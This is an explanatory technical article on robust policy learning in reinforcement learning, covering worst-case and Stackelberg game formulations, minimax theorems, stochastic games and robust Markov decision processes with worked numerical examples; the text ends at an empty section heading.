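# Stackelberg and minimax formulations of robust policy learning under worst-case disturbances

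## Policies, disturbances and the worst-case criterion

Robust policy learning is a branch of reinforcement learning and control theory that seeks decision rules that still perform when an adversary chooses the disturbances, within stated limits. The adversary is often a mathematical device for finding the conditions under which a rule does worst, rather than a real attacker. When the learner tries to raise a score and the adversary tries to lower it, they form a minimax problem, a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. If the learner must also choose its rule before the adversary responds, the problem is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals follow.

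### A robot that may be pushed

In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002), Morimoto and Atkeson simulated a small two-legged robot that had to keep walking while something might push it. The robot had five rigid links, stood about 0.4 metres tall and weighed about 2 kilograms. Its state, the description of its situation at one moment, consisted of an angle and an angular speed for each link, ten numbers in all. Its action was a set of four torques, one at each motorised joint. A policy is a rule that maps what the learner observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The learner is the player whose policy the designer wants to make robust.

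A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard form for problems of this kind. It has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The robot's state therefore has to include speeds, because a leg swinging forward and a leg swinging back can pass through the same angle but move differently afterward.

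The usual score is the discounted return. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) it is, up to notation,

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where π is the policy, P the transition probabilities, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards at successive steps, and γ the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance decides. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every time step it spends walking at full speed, and γ = 0.99. A robot that never falls then has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. One that falls at once gets 0. The discount factor affects computation as well, since the work in most algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ). That quantity is 100 here and would be 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

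A disturbance is anything the adversary may alter within stated limits. Morimoto and Atkeson gave their adversary five extra torques, one at the ankle and one at each of the four joints. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* lists a wider range of options, including states, actions, observations and model parameters. For the robot, a shove changes the state, a weak motor changes the action, a badly calibrated sensor changes the observation, and a heavier load changes how the body responds to a given torque.

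*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* names modelling errors, environments that change over time and actual adversaries as sources of disturbance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya explain why modelling error counts as a disturbance. If the simulator has too little friction in a robot's knee, the real knee moves as though an extra force were resisting it, and the designer can treat that force as a disturbance to the simulated robot. Morimoto and Doya add that such errors can be strongly correlated. The missing friction opposes the knee's motion at every step, so independent random noise is a poor substitute for it in training.

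### Average return and worst-case return

Suppose the robot has two gaits. The fast gait earns a reward of 1 per step and a return of 100 in 99% of conditions. In the other 1%, say a hard shove from the left, the robot falls at once and gets a return of 0. The careful gait earns a reward of 0.9 per step and a return of 90 in all conditions.

| Gait | Ordinary conditions (99%) | Hard shove (1%) | Average | Worst case |
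|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Careful | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The fast gait has an average return of 99, nine points higher than the careful gait. This average does not reveal that the fast gait falls when shoved hard, since a third gait that never fell and earned 0.99 per step would have the same average. Small changes in the frequency of hard shoves or the score for a fall would not reverse the ranking. If a fall scores 0, the careful gait has the higher average only when hard shoves make up more than 10% of conditions. If hard shoves make up 1% of conditions, a fall would have to score below −900.

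A designer who knows how often shoves occur and how much harm a fall does can include both in the average return, and may need no other criterion. The average is less reliable when the 1% shove frequency is a guess or when someone else controls it. Suppose an opponent picks the condition after seeing the gait. The opponent shoves the robot if it uses the fast gait, giving it a return of 0, but can do nothing useful against the careful gait, which gets 90. This comparison doesn't depend on how often shoves occur. A policy's return against this opponent is its worst-case return, the lowest expected return it can get over all permitted disturbances.

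More realistic cases involve the same trade-off. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) describes an aggressive treatment plan that may give most patients the best outcome but harm a minority. Rigter also doubts that passengers or regulators would be much reassured to hear that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes. However, Rigter also states the objection that worst-case reasoning can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to guard against a highly unlikely one. In the table, the loss is ten points in 99% of conditions; in general, it depends on which disturbances the designer permits. Risk-sensitive methods are a compromise because they penalise bad outcomes according to their likelihood, but they need those likelihoods, unlike the worst-case criterion.

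Write D for the set of permitted disturbances. The worst-case objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{d\in D}\;J(\pi,d).$$

The inner minimum is a policy's return under the disturbance that lowers it the most, and the outer maximum is the highest of these returns over all policies. When the adversary chooses the transition probabilities, D is an uncertainty set and the problem is a robust MDP. Grand-Clément proves that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy attains the maximum. If the uncertainty set includes its boundary, every policy also has a worst case that attains the minimum.

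Call the best policy π\* and its worst-case return v. Then

$$J(\pi^{*},d)\;\ge\;v\qquad\text{for every } d\in D,$$

and that is all the criterion guarantees: one lower bound that holds for every permitted disturbance, however likely or unlikely. In milder conditions the robot may do much better than v.

The bound holds only for disturbances in D. If D contains shoves of up to 20 newtons, the bound guarantees nothing about a shove of 21. It also does not cover each single walk, because J is an expectation. Rigter points out that the usual robust objective is averse to uncertainty about which MDP is the true one, but neutral towards the randomness within each MDP. A gait with a worst-case return of 90 might earn 100 on nine walks out of ten and fall at once on the tenth.

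In simulation, Morimoto and Atkeson compared a walking controller from their minimax method with one from the standard version of the same method and with a hand-tuned one. Without disturbances, the minimax controller's mean squared torque was 3.86, against 3.54 for the standard controller and 7.50 for the hand-tuned one. Robustness therefore required about 9% more effort than the standard controller used. They then added joint friction that none of the controllers had in its model. At a base level of friction, all three kept walking. At three times that level, the standard controller fell after 24 steps and the hand-tuned one after 49, while the minimax controller was still walking when the trial ended at 1,000 steps.

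This is good evidence about friction but weaker evidence about worst cases. The experimenters chose the friction and did not search for the most damaging disturbance, so the 1,000 steps are a result for one hard condition and do not set a lower bound on performance. The minimax controller also performed worse with a wrong model than with a corrected one. Under the strong friction, its cost fell from 17.1 to 11.3 after the robot learned the friction from its own walking data and the experimenters recomputed the controller. In a second paper titled *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, Morimoto, Zeglin and Atkeson (2003) later applied the method to the swing-leg movements of a real biped.

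### The terms of the game

In game theory, a player's best response is the choice that is optimal for that player against a given choice by the other. The adversary's best response to the fast gait is the shove, and the learner's best response to a shove that is sure to come is the careful gait. Neyman observes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a player in a multi-step game faces an ordinary MDP if all opponents follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state. Any method that solves MDPs will therefore compute a best response to such opponents.

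A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The worst-case objective describes such a game because one player tries to increase J and the other tries to decrease it. In a general-sum game, the gains and losses need not cancel. For example, a person who shoves the robot in a corridor may only want to get past, and may not care whether it falls.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, it is also called a saddle point. The careful gait and the shove form an equilibrium. If the learner switches to the fast gait, its return drops from 90 to 0, and if the adversary holds back the shove, the return stays at 90. The careful gait and ordinary conditions do not form an equilibrium, because the learner could gain ten points by switching to the fast gait.

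In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that is best for it given that the follower will see it and best-respond, and the follower then plays that response. When the learner leads, it again commits to the careful gait, worth 90. The two ideas agree in this example, but in other games the order of play changes the result.

### Origins

Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces the theorem to a talk that von Neumann gave in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. Émile Borel had written about games earlier in the 1920s without proving the theorem, and von Neumann said he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs of his paper. For two players whose gains add up to zero, the theorem is "Max Min = Min Max". If both players may randomise over finitely many strategies, the most that one can guarantee equals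 the least to which the other can hold that player.

The 1928 paper also introduced the idea of a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation that might arise. This reduces a long game to a single choice by each player. The worst-case objective uses the same idea. In it, π specifies what the robot would do in every state, so one maximisation can cover an entire walk.

The roles of leader and follower come from economics. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934; English translation 2011), Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets with few sellers or buyers, including those in which a leading firm moves first and the other firms move after it. The economist Eric Maskin, in his endorsement of the translation, credits von Stackelberg's model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, a later concept in which every player's plan must remain optimal from each point of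 the game onward. Applied to the robot, this means judging a commitment by its return against the reply the adversary would actually choose.

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games played over a sequence of randomly changing states, while operations researchers were beginning to use MDPs for problems such as managing inventories. Both players act at every step, and their actions jointly determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley assumed a positive chance that play ends at each step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). This is equivalent to discounting, with γ = 0.99 corresponding to a 1% chance of stopping after every step.

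Shapley proved that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a value, the return that the first player can secure and beyond which the second need not let it go. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, restate the characterisation. Apart from a scale factor, the values v(s) of the states are the only solution of

$$v(s)=\operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big[\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big],$$

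where a is the learner's action, b is the adversary's, and "val" is the minimax value of the one-step game whose payoffs stand in the brackets. The long game thus breaks up into one small von Neumann game per state. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so neither needs to remember earlier pushes. Shapley's adversary acts afresh at every step, whereas the adversary in Grand-Clément's basic robust MDP picks one set of transition probabilities before the first step and keeps to it.

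Morimoto and Doya brought the adversary into reinforcement learning in a conference paper that preceded their 2005 journal article of the same title. They took the idea from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits how far disturbances can be amplified into errors. Their "actor" learns the control, while a "disturber" learns the worst disturbance by trying to lower the actor's score. The disturbance has no hard limit, but the score includes a bonus that grows with the square of the disturbance, which discourages the disturber from making it large.

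They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing up and hold upright. Near the upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned value function matched the analytical solution from H∞ theory. For the full swing-up, they trained a robust and a standard controller on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both controllers succeeded, and the standard one needed fewer swings. When the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could swing the pendulum up.

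*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) still uses this design, a zero-sum game derived from H∞ control between a controller and an adversary, now with deep neural networks and a quadrotor drone. Its objective is a cost, so the signs are reversed, and the controller minimises it while the adversary maximises it.

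## Who moves first: minimax and Stackelberg formulations

In the game of the two gaits, the learner gets a return of 90 whichever player commits first. In other games, the order changes both the return and the best policy, so a designer has to choose the order that matches the conditions where the policy will run.

### The advantage of moving second

Let x be the learner's choice and y the adversary's. For any particular pair x′ and y′,

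$$\min_{y} J(x',y)\;\le\;J(x',y')\;\le\;\max_{x} J(x,y').$$

The first inequality holds because y′ is one of the choices over which the minimum runs, and the second holds because x′ is one of the choices over which the maximum runs. The left side does not involve y′ and the right side does not involve x′. The inequality therefore survives when x′ makes the left side as large as possible and y′ makes the right side as small as possible:

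$$\max_{x}\min_{y} J(x,y)\;\le\;\min_{y}\max_{x} J(x,y).$$

On the left, the learner commits and the adversary responds; on the right, the order is reversed. So in a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by moving second and seeing the other's choice.

The order of moves can change the learner's return. Suppose each player picks a point on a line segment of length one, and the return is J(x,y) = (x − y)², so the learner wants to be far from the adversary. If the learner commits first, the adversary picks the same point and the return is 0. If the adversary commits first, the learner goes to the farther end. The adversary's best commitment is therefore the midpoint, since any other point leaves more than half the segment on one side, and the return is (1/2)² = 1/4.

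A learner that has to commit first can recover the whole difference by randomising. Suppose it commits to a coin flip between 0 and 1, and the adversary knows about the coin but must choose before it lands. The expected return is

$$\tfrac12\,y^2+\tfrac12\,(1-y)^2=\tfrac14+\left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14 .$$

No other commitment guarantees more, because an adversary at the midpoint keeps the return at or below 1/4 for every x. The coin helps only while its outcome is hidden, because an adversary that sees the outcome moves to the same end and brings the return back to 0.

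### When the order does not matter

The two values coincide in von Neumann's theorem because randomising over finitely many options makes the expected return linear in each player's probabilities. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) replaces linearity with weaker conditions. Both players choose from convex, compact sets (roughly, sets without gaps or missing edges), though a corollary requires only one of the sets to be compact. The return must be quasi-concave in the learner's choice, which means that for every level c the choices with a return of at least c form a convex set. It must also be quasi-convex in the adversary's choice, which means that the choices with a return of at most c form a convex set. Finally, the return must satisfy a mild continuity condition in each player's choice.

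The line game violates the condition on the learner's side. With the adversary at the midpoint, the learner gets at least 0.16 at any point between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1, but less at the points in between. Randomising removes the problem by making the return linear in the learner's probabilities. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) cites a general result, Glicksberg's 1952 theorem, that the order of moves doesn't matter if J is continuous, both sets of choices are compact and both players may randomise.

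Sion gives a game that shows why the continuity requirement is needed. Both players choose a number from 0 to 1. The return is 0 if the learner's number is below 1/2 and the adversary's is exactly 0, or if the learner's number is at least 1/2 and the adversary's is exactly 1. Otherwise it is 1. Whoever moves second can always get the return they want, so the value is 0 when the learner moves first and 1 when the adversary does, even though the return is quasi-concave for the learner and quasi-convex for the adversary. The values differ because the return drops suddenly at 1/2. When the adversary plays 1, the learner gets 1 from every number below 1/2 but 0 from 1/2 itself.

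For multi-step games, the equality follows from Shapley's division of the game into one von Neumann game per state. The argument requires policies that can set their action probabilities freely at every state.

Neural networks usually do not offer that freedom. The learner now chooses a vector of network parameters, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that the return is in general neither concave in the learner's parameters nor convex in the adversary's. If one network steers a robot to the left of a pillar and another steers it to the right, choosing between them by coin flip avoids the pillar every time, but a network with parameters halfway between theirs may steer the robot straight into it.

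The two values are equal whenever each player's networks can represent one of Shapley's optimal strategies, which qualifies Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the values differ in general. In that case the learner can guarantee the value v of the game by committing first, and the adversary can hold the learner to v by committing first, so the inequality above makes the two values equal. This is true whatever the shape of the return in parameter space, because Sion's conditions are sufficient for equality but not necessary, and the values depend only on which policies the networks can represent, not on how the parameters encode them. The values can differ when the networks leave out the strategies they would need, as a deterministic network does in the line game. Even when the values are equal, finding the right parameters may be hard.

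One could restore the equality by brute force, drawing a whole network at random before each deployment. Jin and colleagues bound how many networks such a lottery needs. Let d be the number of parameters the adversary controls and R a bound on how much the return can vary. Up to a constant factor,

$$N = d\,(R/\varepsilon)^2\log(R/\varepsilon)$$

learner networks, drawn with equal probability, are enough to come within ε of the best randomised guarantee. For an adversary with 1,000 parameters and an ε of one tenth of R, this is about 230,000 networks times the constant. Fewer may do, as in the line game, where two points suffice, but the bound gives no practical recipe for large networks.

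### Is a deployed policy a commitment?

Jin and colleagues decide which order the learner should train for by looking at how people use adversarial training, where one player picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that does it the most harm. They consider Nash equilibrium the wrong target here because it was designed for games in which neither player sees the other's choice first. Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a designer chooses a policy and only afterwards exposes it to a range of uncertain environments. On this account, the learner is a Stackelberg leader and should maximise its return given the adversary's best response.

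Another advantage of the Stackelberg formulation is that its solution exists under weak conditions. Jin and colleagues show that continuity of J and compact sets of choices are enough, even when neither player randomises. A Nash equilibrium may not exist in that setting. Their example is J(x,y) = sin(x + y), where both players can choose any number. For any y, the learner can choose x to maximise J, but the adversary can then change y to minimise it, so one of them can always do better by moving. The line game also has no equilibrium in single points, because the adversary does best by choosing the learner's position, and the learner then does better by moving away.

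The argument from deployment is convincing when someone can study the finished policy. A person who buys the same model of robot, or obtains a copy of its network, can search for a shove that topples it. But moving first is not enough to make the policy a leader. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that the follower must also be able to observe the leader's policy.

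A slippery warehouse floor fits the leader-follower model less well. The floor was there before the robot, but the learner did not see it when choosing the policy, and the floor does not respond to the policy, so it is neither leader nor follower. The max-min criterion still makes sense because its lower bound does not depend on where the disturbance came from. Here the designer uses it for protection against ignorance, and the imagined follower is a way of computing that protection.

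The deterministic Stackelberg criterion can give poor protection. In the line game, every fixed point x has a worst-case return of 0, so the criterion gives a learner that cannot randomise no reason to prefer one x over another. Yet if y is drawn uniformly from the line, independently of x, either end returns 1/3 on average and the midpoint returns only 1/12.

Huang and colleagues' experiments also don't match the situation their argument describes. In one, a simulated lunar lander faces delays between a command and its execution. The adversary could pick a new delay of 0 to 10 steps at every time step during training, but the experimenters held the delay constant throughout each test episode. In the other, a car merges onto a highway beside another car, whose aggressiveness was fixed at a range of different levels for testing. These are reasonable tests of whether a policy copes with varied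 conditions, but neither includes a follower that studies the finished policy and looks for its weakness, so they can't show that the Stackelberg formulation is better against one.

A learner can also exploit a constant disturbance by finding out what it is. Suppose the players repeat the line game with γ = 0.99, the adversary must keep the same y throughout, and the learner sees its reward after each round. A learner that always plays the same point can end up with 0. If it instead plays 0 in the first round, it receives y², works out y, and then plays the farther end forever. Its worst case is y = 1/2, where it receives 1/4 per round, for a discounted return of 25. If the adversary can choose a new y every round, a deterministic learner can guarantee only 0, because the adversary can predict each of its moves.

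Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find the same effect in robust MDPs. A policy that uses past transitions can sometimes beat every policy that depends only on the current state, because the learner can use its actions to find out how a fixed adversary behaves. Whether this happens depends on what the adversary may vary and whether the learner may randomise. The learner is still a leader in these cases, because it commits to a rule for learning and the adversary responds to that rule.

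### Knowing the policy and seeing the action

So far the adversary has responded to a whole policy, but the order of moves within a time step also matters. The adversary may know the learner's rule, including any probabilities in it, but not the action the rule has just produced, or it may see the action before choosing the disturbance. The value of the line game is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

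| What each player knows when choosing | Best return the learner can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The adversary sees the learner's point | 0 |
| The adversary knows the odds of the learner's coin, but not the outcome | 1/4 |
| The learner sees the adversary's point | 1/4 |

Randomising within a step does not help the learner against an adversary that sees the action. The learner's expected return is an average of the worst-case returns of its possible actions, which cannot exceed the highest of them, so it can do at least as well by choosing the action with the best worst case. In Shapley's stochastic games, the players choose simultaneously at each step, and the learner may need to randomise.

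Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, deliberately give the adversary this last look. Their subject is robot safety, and at every time step their equation for the value of a state contains

$$\max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big),$$

where s is the current state, u the control, d the disturbance and f the rule that produces the next state. They call the adversary's position an "instantaneous information advantage" and choose it because they want a worst-case analysis. It is the cautious choice, since by the max-min inequality it can only lower the computed value.

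An adversary that sees the agent's action before choosing its own is realistic in some applications but not in others. Wang, Si and colleagues discuss a shop that orders stock each day without knowing what customers will want. If the adversary sees the order, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Customers who know nothing about the order can't coordinate against it in this way, so Wang and colleagues consider it more natural to let the adversary's choice of demand depend only on the current stock. Someone tugging on a robot's leash is closer to an adversary that sees the action, because that person can feel which way the robot is pulling.

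The distinction is smaller for a deterministic policy, because an adversary that knows the policy and the current state can work out the action in advance. In a discounted zero-sum game where the learner can choose its action separately at every state, committing to the whole policy then has the same value as leading at each step. Wang, Hu and colleagues warn that the two kinds of Stackelberg equilibrium do not agree in general. With a neural network, for example, changing a parameter to improve the action in one state also changes the actions in others, so the best whole policy may not be the best response at each step.

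When the game is not zero-sum, they can also differ because a whole policy can contain a threat. For example, a person stuck behind a delivery robot in a corridor can wait or shove. If the person waits, the robot gets 10 and the person gets 2. If the person shoves, the robot gets 7 and the person gets 3 if the robot carries on, but they get 4 and 0 if it stops and blocks the corridor. A robot that decides at each step will carry on after a shove, since 7 is more than 4, and a person who expects this will shove. If the robot is known to be committed to stopping after any shove, the person waits, so the robot gets 10 and never has to stop. In a zero-sum game, committing to such a threat gains the learner nothing, because anything that hurts the adversary helps the learner, who would do it anyway.

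### Ties and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the follower aims to minimise J, so the leader's problem is the max-min problem. If the follower has several best responses, they all give the same J, so it doesn't matter to the leader which one the follower picks. Garrido-Merchán adds that the difference between leader and follower is then immaterial. This is true when both players can randomise, but not in the line game with single points, where moving first lowers the learner's payoff by 1/4.

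In a general-sum game, two responses that are equally good for the follower may give the leader very different payoffs. Garrido-Merchán works through a small example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so in simultaneous play the leader plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing top with probability p, the follower gets p from left and 1 − p from right. The follower therefore plays right whenever p is below 1/2, and the leader gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. The leader wants p as high as possible while the follower still plays right. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower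 plays right but 1.5 if it plays left.

A "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium resolves the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader chooses p = 1/2 and gets 3.5. A "weak" one resolves it against the leader, which leaves no best commitment because the leader's payoff rises from 3.49 at p = 0.49 to 3.499 at p = 0.499 but drops to 1.5 at p = 1/2. A leader restricted to deterministic policies still gains from committing here, since committing to bottom makes the follower play right and gives the leader 3, capturing two thirds of the available gain. Garrido-Merchán says that such a leader gains nothing in this game, which is inconsistent with the table.

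For robustness the unfavourable convention is the natural one, and Huang and colleagues build it into their definition. With a policy π, a follower's choice d and a set B(π) of the follower's best responses, the leader solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{d\in B(\pi)} J(\pi,d).$$

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) applies the same caution to games with several followers. The followers may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. The leader has no reason to expect the one it prefers, so it plans for the one that is worst for it.

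Huang and colleagues also state a proposition adapted from a textbook by Başar and Olsder. If the follower has exactly one best response to each of the leader's policies, the leader's return in any Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the follower is best-responding to the leader's policy. Because this response is unique, the leader can commit to the same policy and get the same response and return, so its best commitment gives a return at least as high.

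Without uniqueness, the argument fails at the second step. Suppose the leader has only one policy and the follower is indifferent between passing on the left, which gives the leader 10, and passing on the right, which gives the leader 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the best Nash return is 10, but the Stackelberg return under the unfavourable convention is 0.

A weaker result holds without the condition. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in finite games with randomisation, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number unless the game's payoffs have special coincidences. As a set, these payoffs are at least as good as the leader's Nash payoffs. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) also analyses the exceptional games. In the passing example, both sets run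 from 0 to 10, so neither is better, and the leader loses only if one compares the lowest payoff from leading with the highest Nash payoff.

The uniqueness condition almost never holds literally for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameter vector but not the policy. Such ties don't affect the proof, which only requires that every best response give the leader the same return. This is always true in a zero-sum game. But if a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, the leader gains nothing over simultaneous play, because the equilibrium return equals the max-min value. A strict gain over every Nash equilibrium requires a general-sum game, such as the one in Huang and colleagues' method, RRL-Stack, where the adversary also benefits from keeping the task solvable.

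## Planning against an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the learner picks a policy and the adversary picks a kernel, a complete table of transition probabilities with one row for each state and action. The adversary must pick from an uncertainty set, which usually contains every kernel close enough to one estimated from data or a simulator. For some uncertainty sets, planning takes little more computation than in an ordinary MDP, but for others, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard. The difference depends mostly on whether the adversary's choice in one state restricts its choices in other states.

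### How far the probabilities may move

For a given state and action, let p̂ be the estimated probabilities of the next states and p the ones the adversary chooses. Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are two common measures of the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\hat p(s')\big|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

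The uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution p whose distance from the nominal distribution p̂ is at most δ. One measure of distance is total variation, the amount of probability that the adversary moves from some next states to others. Another is the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p̂), which depends on the ratios of the probabilities under p to those under p̂. It is infinite if p gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under p̂.

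Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with estimated probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth 8. The risky action is then worth 9, so the learner should take it. But if the adversary can move up to 0.2 of the risky action's probability between the two states, it will move the full 0.2 from the good state to the bad one. This lowers the risky action's value to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the learner should take the safe action instead. The safe action is better whenever the adversary can move more than 0.1.

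This assumes that the designer trusts the estimate for the safe action. If the adversary may also move 0.2 of the safe action's probability to the state worth 0, the safe action is worth 6.4 and the risky one is better again. A KL limit would prevent that move however large δ is, because the estimate gives the bad state no probability after the safe action. That is convenient if the safe action can't lead to the bad state, but dangerous if nobody has seen that transition yet and it is still possible.

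With thousands of next states, the minimisation over p looks expensive. For KL sets, it reduces to a search over a single number. Put a price λ > 0 on divergence, so that the adversary minimises

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)-\delta\big),$$

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. The solution makes p(s′) proportional to p̂(s′)e^{−v(s′)/λ}, so the adversary scales each estimated probability by a factor that is smaller for better states. Substituting this solution and choosing the best price gives

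$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\delta}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\;=\;\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is concave in λ, so a one-dimensional search is enough. For the risky action with δ = 0.154, the best λ is about 7.4. The factor is then 0.26 for the good state and 1 for the bad one, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 7 to 3, and the action is again worth 7. The choice already flips at a δ of about 0.044. The same δ therefore allows different shifts in the probabilities under the two distances, and its appropriate size depends on how much data the estimate is based on.

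### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the adversary can choose each row of the kernel separately, and let 𝒫(s,a) be the set of permitted rows for action a in state s. The best worst-case returns v(s) from the various starting states then satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

After one step, the learner is in some state s′ and faces the same problem from there, with value v(s′) discounted by γ. Choosing one row of the kernel does not restrict the others, so the adversary loses nothing later by picking the row that is worst for the learner now. If the process returns to s, the same row is the worst again. An adversary that must commit to one kernel for the whole run therefore does as much damage as one that can change it.

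Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for v, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most c in every state, then for any action and row the sums on the right differ by at most γc, because the probabilities in a row add up to 1. Taking the minimum over rows and the maximum over actions can't increase this bound, because it holds for every row and action. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution, and the error after t rounds is at most γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds.

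Small changes in the probabilities add up over many steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99 and an estimated 1% chance of falling at each step. Its value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99v, which gives about 50.3. If the adversary can raise the chance of falling to 3%, the equation becomes v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.97v, and the value drops to about 25.2. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration on the second equation produces 1, 1.96 and 2.88 in the first three rounds and reaches 24.8 after 100.

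A policy based on approximate values can fall short of the optimal return by more than the error in those values. Grand-Clément bounds this loss. If the values are within ε of the exact solution, the policy that is best according to them has a worst-case return within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the values could lower the worst-case return by almost 2.

Computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy means solving another MDP to find the adversary's best response. This MDP has the same states as the learner's, its actions are the permitted rows of transition probabilities, and its rewards are the learner's with the opposite sign.

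### Choosing by action or by state

The equation assumes rectangularity by state-action pair, or (s,a)-rectangularity. Satia and Lave used this assumption in 1973, in what Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on robust MDPs. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the modern version, along with algorithms for KL sets and several other kinds of set. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced the name s-rectangularity for a weaker assumption. The adversary still chooses separately in each state, but within a state its choice for one action may restrict its choice for another.

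Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the learner never needs to randomise, because the adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities for each action separately, as if it had seen which action the learner drew.

Under s-rectangularity, a coin can help. In an example that Grand-Clément returns to throughout the notes, the learner starts in a state with two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; for the second, the two probabilities are swapped. Both states lead straight back to the start, and the learner earns 1 on leaving the good one. The adversary picks p between 0 and 1. A learner that always takes the first action gets 0 when p = 0, and one that always takes the second gets 0 when p = 1. If the learner takes each with probability 1/2, it reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. Rewards can come only at every second step, so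 with γ = 0.9 this policy is worth

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 2.37.$$

If the adversary could choose the two rows separately, it would send both actions to the bad state, and the coin would be worth 0.

The learner's best action probabilities can be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2, the learner should take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If the adversary's choices in a state vary along k dimensions, the learner needs to mix at most k + 1 actions there. In both examples the adversary chooses a single number p, so two actions suffice.

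For s-rectangular sets, the guarantee of an optimal policy that depends only on the current state also requires convexity, meaning that if the adversary may choose either of two kernels, it may also choose any weighted average of them. The order of moves then doesn't matter. Grand-Clément proves this by applying Sion's theorem one state at a time and using the Bellman equation to extend the result to the whole problem. The theorem applies at each state because, with the later values fixed, the expected return is linear in the learner's action probabilities and linear in the adversary's rows. It can't be applied directly to the whole problem because the return need not be quasi-concave in the policy or quasi-convex in the kernel. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, convexity is unnecessary. For given later values, the worst row for each action is the same however the learner mixes its actions, so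 knowing the mix doesn't help the adversary.

### Sequential and simultaneous games

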